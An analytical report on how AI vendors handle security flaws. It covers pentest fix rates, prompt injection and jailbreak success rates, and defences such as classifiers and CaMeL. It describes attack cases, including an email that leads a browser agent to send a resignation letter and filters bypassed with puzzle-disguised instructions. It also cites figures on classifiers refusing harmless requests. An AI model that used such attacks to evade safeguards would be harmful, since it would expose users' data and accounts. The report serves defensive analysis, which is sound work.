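Higher stakes seem to have affected how seriously vendors classified a flaw more than how quickly they fixed it. Microsoft accepted EchoLeak and SearchLeak as critical and published CVEs for both. In each case Microsoft ran the service, held the customer's data and could not easily blame an employee for receiving an email. Vendors rejected reports more often when they could hold a programmer responsible for opening a project, visiting a page or approving an action. In those cases the attacker could still steal keys to a company's systems, and the likely harm was sometimes just as great.

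Passing responsibility to the deployer makes sense when the deployer knows more about the danger and can prevent it more easily. A business, for example, knows which of its programmers handle strangers' code and can restrict their computers. Passing on responsibility does not make sense when the vendor could remove the danger for everyone with a small change, as Cursor could, or when the deployer cannot know about the danger. Anthropic left customers of its code reviewer to manage the remaining risk but told them about it only in the documentation. It did not issue an advisory, which would have alerted customers on old versions.

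## Fix rates from security tests and surveys

Published cases cannot show what share of flaws companies fix, because researchers choose which ones to write about. Penetration tests are better suited to this, because an organisation pays testers to break into its system and list the flaws they find, including dull ones as well as dramatic ones. Cobalt, which sells such tests, has reported how many flaws its customers then fixed.

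The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests by Cobalt at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of flaws in AI applications high-risk, compared with 12% of flaws in all tests. Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI flaws, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

Most of these organisations are deployers, or software companies that have built a product on somebody else's model. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google handles reported flaws. Cobalt also benefits from alarming numbers, though it gave the data to Cyentia for independent analysis. Cobalt's 2025 report describes the AI tests only as "a specific subset" of the total, so a few customers with long lists of flaws could strongly affect the rate.

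| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flaws rated high-risk | 32% | 32% | 12% in all tests (2026) |
| High-risk AI flaws fixed | 21% | 38% | 69% in all tests (2025), 77% for APIs (2026) |
| Time to fix high-risk AI flaws | 19 days | 36 days | 39 days for the median organisation, all high-risk flaws (2026) |

### Comparing the fix rates

Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk flaws. Comparing this with the 38% for AI would be misleading, because the 86% describes an organisation in the middle of the range, whereas the 38% appears to pool all organisations' flaws. If nine organisations each fix nine of their ten flaws and a tenth fixes 40 of its 200, the typical organisation has fixed 90%, but together they have fixed 121 of 290, or 42%.

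Two better comparisons both show a lower fix rate for AI applications. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a fix rate of 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a rate of 69% for all serious flaws, compared with 21% for AI. Some of the gap may arise because AI applications are newer and their owners may have had less time to fix what the testers found.

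### More repairs and a longer wait

The median time to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 to 36 days while the fix rate was improving. This can happen without anybody working more slowly, because the median covers only fixed flaws. Suppose testers find 100 flaws and organisations fix the 21 easiest. The median is the 11th-fastest fix, at 19 days. The next year, organisations fix 21 similar flaws just as quickly, plus 17 harder ones that take longer. The median of these 38 fixes lies between the 19th and 20th fastest, which are among the slowest of the easy ones, and could well be 36 days.

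Cobalt gives this explanation, saying that teams made only the easy repairs in 2025 and have since started on flaws that require a redesign, help from a vendor or retraining of the model. This is plausible, but Cobalt doesn't give repair times for each kind of flaw, and the median would also rise if teams were working more slowly. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Cobalt calls the 19 days a mean in its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) but a median in the 2026 post. A few very slow repairs usually pull a mean above the median, so if the 19 days is a mean, the true increase could be larger.

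Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends measuring the half-life instead, which is the time organisations take to fix half of all their flaws, including those still open. For high-risk flaws of all kinds, the half-life was 10 days at the best tenth of organisations and 249 days at the worst. Organisations have fixed fewer than half of their high-risk AI flaws, so a simple count gives no half-life for these flaws.

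The large gap between organisations suggests that management matters a great deal, since Cyentia found that the best and worst started with about the same share of high-risk flaws. Cyentia links faster repairs to continuous testing, which Cobalt sells. But a well-run company may both buy more tests and repair its flaws sooner, without the testing causing the faster repairs.

### Whether the model is to blame

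In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low fix rate mainly to model flaws that security staff "often cannot fix directly". He had told SC Media in 2025 that a user who needs a corrected model depends entirely on its provider. If he is right, many flaws stay open because the vendor does not or cannot fix them, and the deployer's priorities matter less.

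Cobalt's figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the AI flaws in its 2026 data, and testers apparently rated 34.4% of those high-risk, so it would account for about 40% of all high-risk AI flaws. Even if organisations fixed none of the prompt injection flaws, they could have fixed at most 64% of the other high-risk flaws, compared with 77% for APIs. The lack of a complete remedy for prompt injection could explain most of the gap, but probably not all. Some of the other flaws, such as a tendency to reveal private data, also come from the model.

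SQL injection was the most common flaw in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024, making up 19.4% of findings, and fixing it does not require a new model.

Deployers can also limit flaws that they cannot remove. In one of Cobalt's case studies, testers used prompt injection to make a financial company's fraud detection system reveal customers' personal information. The fix included limiting the model to the data it needed, as David C advises. In another case study, testers got a tutoring chatbot to discuss human reproduction with students. Cobalt treats this as a safety concern, but it didn't let anyone read data or run commands without permission. Some of the AI flaws in these tests may therefore be closer to jailbreaks than to data leaks, and a company could reasonably leave them for later.

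Cobalt's 2025 report gives more weight to commercial pressure than Ollmann does. It says that companies racing to add AI features bring in their security teams late and press them to approve a launch. It also says that companies often put speed first if a flaw seems unlikely to cause a major breach, serious damage to their reputation or a penalty. Such a company considers its own losses and may ignore the harm to other people, as in the economic model of neglect. But the test results show only which flaws organisations fixed, so the reasons given are Cobalt's interpretation.

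### What security staff say

For the 2025 report, the research firm Emerald Research surveyed 450 security leaders, managers and practitioners on Cobalt's behalf. In Cobalt's summary, 52% of the leaders said they were "getting pressure to support speed at the cost of security", but its announcement does not give the wording of the question. The figure does not show whether the leaders gave in or whether the pressure concerned AI. Security leaders have probably always felt some pressure of this kind, so a comparable figure from before the AI boom would make this one more informative.

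The 2026 survey also had 450 respondents, half leaders and half practitioners, according to Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). It was double-blind, which presumably means respondents did not know who had commissioned it and Cobalt did not know who they were. Among top executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, compared with only 15% of practitioners. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) adds that many organisations aim to fix high-risk flaws within seven days, but the median organisation takes 39.

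Practitioners have some reason to exaggerate their difficulties, but the 39-day figure suggests that their account is more accurate than the executives'. Executives who think repairs are on time have no reason to pay for more engineers or postpone a launch. Some neglect may therefore happen because executives are misinformed, although those under pressure to launch may also prefer not to ask whether repairs are late.

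In the same survey, 61% wanted a "strategic pause" to prepare their defences against AI-driven threats, up from 48% a year earlier, while 97% said they were adding AI to their software and services. Respondents may be under pressure to launch products they consider unsafe. But AI-driven threats include attackers who use AI, so respondents could be worried about those attackers and still be comfortable with their own chatbots.

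About 19% of organisations said they had had a security incident involving AI. Prompt injection played a part in 34% of these incidents, or roughly 6% of all organisations. This gives some support to the view that the danger is still small, but the true share could be much higher, because another 18% were unsure whether they had had an incident and 19% preferred not to answer.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 86% of businesses deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank third-party software as a top risk. The 86% figure covers vendors' tools in general, not only AI. Vendors have less to gain from careful testing if they can sell to most of these customers without showing test results.

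Buyers may be unable to get good proof that an AI product is secure. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with 15 people in industry, reports that even a customer who visits a data centre and examines its systems has to trust that it will be secure. As a result, participants could not assure their own clients that their AI systems were secure. Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market have much the same problem.

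### Interviews with people who build and test AI

Interviews can reveal motives that a fix rate cannot. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or closely with red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its failings before the public does. Eleven said this testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late launch.

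One tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. Its leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, even though the defenders had no way to repair the weakness. The leaders knew about a serious security flaw but seem to have treated the test as the problem.

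An engineer at an online shopping company said it put shareholders first because regulators were unlikely to single it out as long as at least one competitor complied less with AI safety requirements. The engineer also thought that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. This is direct evidence of a commercial motive, but it comes from one company and concerns AI safety in general rather than security flaws in particular.

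The study has several weaknesses as evidence about security flaws. Much of the participants' work concerned harmful content, several were university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through others, who may have suggested people with similar complaints. The interviews also cannot show how common such pressure is in China, let alone at American AI companies.

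*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) reports more mixed views from inside Microsoft. One participant wanted more willingness to slow down for privacy and security, "even if that means we lose initial market leading status". Another was not especially worried, because Microsoft had "solid privacy & security controls" around its AI tools. Neither participant described a known flaw that Microsoft had left unfixed.

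Developers may also create flaws without noticing them. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, 12 of 14 participants did not mention security in their first request to the assistant. One participant blamed executives for pushing AI tools without understanding their weaknesses. But the participants were working on a research task, and one said the same code would not have been good enough in a real job. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an older study of 72 machine-learning practitioners, which found little awareness of security threats because functionality came first. A company can only neglect a flaw it knows about, so these studies mainly help explain why there are so many flaws to fix.

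### Open-source software as a comparison

Volunteers maintain much open-source software and have no launch deadlines, so their fix rate gives some idea of how many flaws stay open without commercial pressure. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source projects for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives 75 patches for an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%.

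Anthropic says these numbers are low because many reports were still within the customary 90 days, maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

By 2 November the total had risen to 5,087 reported flaws, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). This rate still understates the share that maintainers will eventually patch, because it includes flaws that Anthropic had reported only days before. A fairer calculation uses the 1,596 reports from May, which were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

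That is an approximate ceiling. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and it later removed duplicates from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some reports may also be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Still, the ceiling is close to the 38% that Cobalt's customers achieved for high-risk AI flaws. Overworked volunteers can also have low fix rates, so a low rate is weak evidence of commercial pressure.

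Companies that sell AI products have advantages over these volunteers because they can hire engineers and they control their own code. Mozilla, which employs engineers to work on its open-source browser, Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing a Claude model. Anthropic says that businesses used its security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. However, Anthropic is promoting a product and does not say how many flaws those businesses left open.

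## Whether flaws yield when companies spend on defences

Test results from 2025 and 2026 show that spending on defences has made a large difference to some prompt injection and jailbreak flaws and a much smaller one to others. AI companies argue that leaving such flaws open is no sign of neglect, because nobody can remove them the way Mozilla's engineers removed coding errors from Firefox. But if nothing could be done about these flaws, spending would have made little difference to any of them.

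### The argument that no complete remedy exists

David C makes the strongest case that spending may not fix language models' vulnerability to injected instructions. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with few privileges can trick it into misusing its own greater ones. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Researchers are trying to add that separation afterwards by detecting injected instructions, training models to put the developer's instructions first, and marking outside text as data.

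The software company Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes another problem with putting a filter in front of the model. The filter usually runs on a smaller, cheaper model, so an attacker can disguise an instruction as a puzzle that only the main model can solve. A filter as powerful as the main model would catch more, but it would make every answer slower and more expensive.

Published defences have also done badly under serious attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them. In the original tests, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

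In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI accepts that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. A company that sells such a product benefits if customers think the remaining risk is unavoidable, but David C, who works for a government agency and has no product to sell, had reached the same conclusion two weeks earlier.

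The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee, but it is much less useful for predicting how often attacks will succeed. Banks have never eliminated fraud either, yet in Anderson's comparison American banks had far less of it than British ones.

### What testing and training bought

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could test it in a simulation and study the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. It found kinds of attack that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. One malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

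A company that takes the flaw seriously would do this, and OpenAI did it without outside pressure. But its account omits success rates from before and after the change, so customers cannot tell how much safer the agent became.

Anthropic publishes the rates at which attacks on its models succeed. One of its tests gives an attacker 200 attempts at each of several scenarios in which the model operates a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that attacks succeeded in one of 14 scenarios (7%), with or without safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, had succeeded in at least seven.

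Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, and Anthropic may have changed the test between February and July. Even so, an improvement of this size in less than six months strongly suggests that companies can reduce the flaw by working on it.

The results for coding are similar. When the models reasoned at length before acting, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.56% on Opus 5. Anthropic also uses probes, which inspect external text before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the rate for Opus 5 fell to 0.18%.

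A low attack success rate can also mean that the attacker was weak. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in an earlier coding test. Five months later, attacks on the newer Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, most likely because Anthropic had made the test harder. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

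A more capable model can be less safe. In tests with a web browser and no safeguards, 29.7% of attempted attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, but only 0.93% succeeded against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on either model succeeded. So a vendor can sell a reasonably safe product built on a fairly vulnerable model if it pays for safeguards.

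Those safeguards come with a setting called auto mode. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but a user can work without auto mode. Anthropic's browser results compare the best protection with none, so they do not cover the probes without auto mode, which many Cowork users will have had.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports one way in which the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Training against known attacks does not prevent a new weakness from appearing in the next model, which is one reason vendors have to keep paying for tests.

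### Why a 1% success rate is still weak

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt. To keep the chance over 100 attempts down to 1%, a vendor would need to cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 0.01%.

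An attacker can easily make a hundred attempts by sending the same email to every employee of a company, or by putting text on a web page and waiting for agents to read it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rightly describes the problem as unsolved and a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and the published figures show that they are not:

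| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | What independence would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Gray Swan, which tests AI security, used different attacks in its two tests, so the first row is not comparable with the rest.

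Assuming that attempts are independent predicts too many successes, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that no attack can exploit an agent at 90 of 100 companies, while each attempt at the other ten has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each company, the attacker will almost certainly have broken into all ten vulnerable companies and none of the others, which is 10% of companies rather than the 63% that independence predicts. Customers as a group fare better than predicted, but the 1% average greatly understates the risk to the ten. A vendor that publishes only a rate per attempt hides this difference, whereas Anthropic's count of scenarios with at least one success reveals some of it.

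Real attackers have some disadvantages compared with testers. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C advises companies to watch for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several to get an attack right. But companies will notice these attempts only if they monitor for them, and an attacker who practises on their own copy of a product makes no failed attempts that the target could detect.

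None of Anthropic's attacks succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in auto mode, but this result needs the same caution. By a common statistical rule, zero failures in 129 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. If the scenarios resemble the way customers use the product, more than 2,000 customers could have a weak spot at a vendor with 100,000 business customers.

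### Differences between vendors

The 2026 Gray Swan test allows a rough comparison between companies. Gray Swan developed it with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), its American counterpart and several AI developers. The attacks try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Within 15 attempts, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The success rates against OpenAI's two other versions of GPT-5.6 were higher still, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic, at 16.5%.

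Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models came out ahead, so the results deserve some suspicion. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as the public can use them, which would tend to favour the rivals. The results predate GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's newer models may have caught up.

Anthropic says that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because Gray Swan's participants developed the attacks partly against that model. In the earlier test, The Decoder reports, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 did better than those models.

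All of these models process instructions and data as a single stream of text, so this shared limitation cannot explain a tenfold difference between them. One company may have spent more on the problem, had better ideas, or chosen to put its protection outside the model, as OpenAI did with Lockdown Mode, but these figures do not show which explanation is correct.

### Classifiers for the most dangerous subjects

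Companies have made their clearest progress against jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check both the user's messages and the model's answers for dangerous information about these weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

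The first usable version of Anthropic's defence needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day for a hypothetical service handling a million daily requests. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by hired testers, but it refused far too many harmless questions for Anthropic to sell.

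A second generation, which Anthropic described in January 2026, reduced the extra computing to about 1% and the wrongly refused requests to 0.05%, or 500 a day in the same example. It first runs a check that needs very little computing on the main model's internal calculations, and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. This partly avoids Red Hat's dilemma, because the first check uses what the main model has already computed about the text instead of running a second model of the same size. Defences may become much cheaper within a year, so a vendor that rejected one as too expensive should reconsider it.

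The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides outside evidence. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model. Another model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The extra time will stop many amateurs and gives the vendor more opportunity to notice the attack. It will not stop a determined group of experts, and the institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

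The institute found uneven progress. The effectiveness of safeguards varied widely between models and between kinds of harmful request, and companies had built their strongest defences for a few subjects such as biology.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested whether automated attacks could get three Anthropic models to help with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated it harmful. For the two attack methods used on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

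The average therefore got worse between the last two models, but not in every subject. Requests for help with exploiting software flaws or writing ransomware succeeded fairly often against Opus 4.8 and almost never against either version of Fable, which Anthropic sells with strong safeguards on cybersecurity. In the same test, attackers who used persuasion alone got Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation 45.6% of the time. These results fit the idea that jailbreaks become rarer where a company builds special defences. But requests about election interference almost never succeeded against Fable either, so Anthropic's general training may explain part of the improvement.

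Franco had to replace the attacking model before testing Fable 5.1 because a stronger one had become available, so some of the apparent decline may be due to better attacks. The judges also decided whether an answer was harmful, not whether it gave a criminal anything new. Anthropic made a similar distinction when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company replied that some of the answers had not come from the model and the rest contained only general information that was already public, SecurityWeek reported.

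Spending most on biology makes sense if a pathogen could kill thousands of people and a manipulative message usually harms one. But the strongest defences also have commercial value. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. The safeguards therefore help Anthropic sell Fable. A defence that mainly protects a third party whose details are in a customer's inbox brings in much less revenue.

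These safeguards still inconvenience some users. When Fable 5 declines a request on a restricted subject, it can pass the request to the less powerful Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but found the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating for some users. The share of sessions with a switch, less than 5%, is not directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests that the second-generation classifiers wrongly refused, because a session can contain many requests, Fable's filters also cover cybersecurity, and some of the switches were presumably justified.

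Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks for Opus 5.5, choosing to block more harmless requests than it wanted while it worked on reducing their number. A company that cared only about convenience would have launched with loose filters and tightened them after complaints.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

Classifiers and training lower the odds of a successful attack. Some researchers instead try to design systems in which certain attacks cannot work, even if the attacker's text completely misleads the model. One such system is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. David C names their work as one of the first major publications on this approach.

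CaMeL divides the job between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it. The second model reads the notes and fills in the address and the name, but it has no access to tools. An attacker who has added instructions to the notes therefore cannot add a step to the program.

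The attacker might still trick the second model into supplying the wrong address, so ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before sending the document, the software checks the recipient against a rule, for example that they must already have permission to read it. If the address fails the check, the software blocks the message or asks the user.

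In AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes office work, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information and uses fixed rules to block prompt injection, according to PYMNTS.

This loss is much smaller than critics of design defences might expect. David C recommends a simpler rule, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. One of the rule's proponents, quoted by The Record, says it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An assistant under that rule could do little with a stranger's email except summarise it. CaMeL lets an assistant do more because it applies restrictions to each piece of data separately.

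CaMeL's guarantee also covers only unauthorised actions, so an attacker can still make a summary false. The hidden text that made Gemini describe a different meeting would probably still work. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they start clicking yes without reading. Real office tasks are messier than a benchmark's, especially when the assistant cannot plan the steps until it has read the mail, so a commercial product might lose more than 7 percentage points.

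### What "no remedy" leaves a company to answer for

A company can neglect a flaw that nobody can remove if it fails to limit the harm. Suppose prompt injection in a mail assistant causes $20 million of expected harm a year (all the figures here are invented). Probes would cost $2 million a year and prevent $16 million of the harm, so a vendor that does without them is neglecting the flaw. A redesign like CaMeL would cost another $5 million, mostly in lost usefulness, and prevent $3 million of the remaining $4 million. Declining the redesign is triage because it would cost more than the harm it prevents, even though some attacks will still succeed.

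Suppose customers then connect the assistant to their payment systems, and the harm grows tenfold. The redesign would now prevent $30 million of harm for the same $5 million, so a vendor that still declined it would be neglecting the flaw, even though the model hasn't changed. Declining the redesign was sound when the product could only read mail, but the vendor needs to reconsider whenever it adds a tool.

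The fact that a defence is cheap today also does not prove that a company neglected the flaw last year. Anthropic could not have used its second-generation classifiers in 2024 if nobody had invented them. But how soon such defences are invented depends partly on how much companies spend on research, which is what Leike complained about at OpenAI. OpenAI's work on Atlas suggests that by late 2025 it was spending seriously on defences against prompt injection.

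OpenAI relies partly on users to limit the harm. It advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow instructions and check its requests for confirmation. The advice is sensible, but many users will never read it, and following it makes the product less convenient.

Some open flaws, such as Cursor's coding error and the website on Antigravity's default list, did not depend on solving prompt injection at all.

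## Whether losses, customers and law make security pay

Cursor sells to businesses, which should have given it a good reason to fix its coding error quickly. If a flaw in a business product exposes contracts, customer records or passwords, the business that bought it loses money and knows which vendor to blame. It has lawyers and a purchasing department, so it can sue, cancel its contract or demand better terms, and news of the theft may put off other buyers. An individual who pays $20 a month can do little of this. On this argument, the pursuit of profit that led vendors to rush out chatbots should also make them more careful as they sell more to businesses.

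Even a small chance of losing business customers can be expensive. Take a vendor with 2,000 customers that each pay $500,000 a year (all figures here are invented). If a theft drove away 2% of them, the vendor would lose $20 million a year in sales. If a known flaw has a 5% chance of leading to such a theft, the expected loss is $1 million, five times the cost of a $200,000 repair. A vendor that cared only about its own profit would make that repair. But it would not give up a feature that brings in $5 million of profit to avoid a $1 million expected loss, even if a theft would cost its customers $500 million.

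The risk of losing customers should therefore lead companies to make cheap repairs more reliably than it leads them to restrict what a product can do. By this reasoning, Cursor's long delay was probably bad for Cursor too, unless it expected very few customers to leave.

### Thefts that passed through AI products

In August 2025 thieves reached hundreds of companies' data through Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Drift held tokens, digital keys that let it use a customer's other software without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August to export records from Salesforce, where companies keep customer information. They then searched the records for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Google told The Hacker News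 (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The thieves do not seem to have tricked Drift's AI model. Any program with the same tokens would have been equally useful to them. But an AI assistant needs access to a company's data to be of much use, so as AI products spread, thieves have more connections of this kind to steal. Larsen and colleagues do not describe a flaw that Salesloft knew about and did not fix, so the theft is evidence of losses but not of neglect.

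Customers had to do much of the cleanup. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all its connected tokens as potentially compromised, replace them, and check the connected systems for signs of a break-in. If 700 organisations each spent a hypothetical $50,000 on this, the total would be $35 million, excluding any losses from misuse of the data.

Salesloft suffered as well. On 20 August Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace until further notice. Google later cut Drift's connection to Google's business mail. These were severe penalties because Drift works by connecting to other companies' software, and the first came within two weeks of the earliest known theft. This is good evidence that the market can punish a vendor quickly. However, Salesforce and Google were able to disconnect Drift for everyone, whereas nobody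 can remove Microsoft from its own cloud.

The losses were far larger at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange from which hackers stole about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the hackers had already learned who he worked with. In September they lured a second engineer into a fake job interview with a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that approves transfers.

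Sources disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who let AI write their software. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only novelty was the use of the victim's own AI. The other steps included reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he said "none of it required a model". Segal's reading fits Binance's timeline better, because the hackers had broken into two computers before they used the AI tool. They might have managed without it, though perhaps more slowly.

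The tool was Binance's own, so no AI vendor risked losing a customer. Binance bore the loss and has promised to cover its customers, so it should have had about as strong a reason to be careful as any company could. If Segal is right, it still left a permission too broad, which suggests that making a company pay for harm does not by itself make it competent.

Binance's customers withdrew a net $5.2 billion in the 46 hours after the exchange allowed withdrawals again, according to *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…출금 재개 46시간 동안 52억 달러 순유출* (채, 2026). Some had probably been waiting for access to their money. Even so, customers can evidently leave quickly when a loss is public and moving takes minutes, whereas a business with an AI assistant built into its systems would need much longer.

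### Why business customers rarely leave

JPMorgan ought to be one of the hardest customers for a vendor to ignore. In April 2025 its chief information security officer wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that "fierce competition" had led software companies to put new features ahead of robust security. Over three years, break-ins at suppliers had forced the bank to isolate some of them from its systems. Opet asked for secure default settings and continuous evidence that protections work, instead of annual compliance checks, and urged other buyers to reject risky connections until vendors offered something better. One example of such a connection was an AI calendar service that can read a company's mail.

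The letter supports both sides. JPMorgan, a large buyer, was demanding security and had already isolated some suppliers after break-ins. But Opet names no supplier that the bank dropped over an unexploited flaw. He also writes that companies have "little choice" but to rely on a few leading providers, which often sell their software only as an online service. If JPMorgan could get what it wanted in private negotiations, it would have had less reason to write an open letter. Opet was writing about software in general, and a buyer naturally wants its suppliers to spend more on protecting it. Still, a customer's complaint about haste is better evidence than one from a rival or a security company with something to sell.

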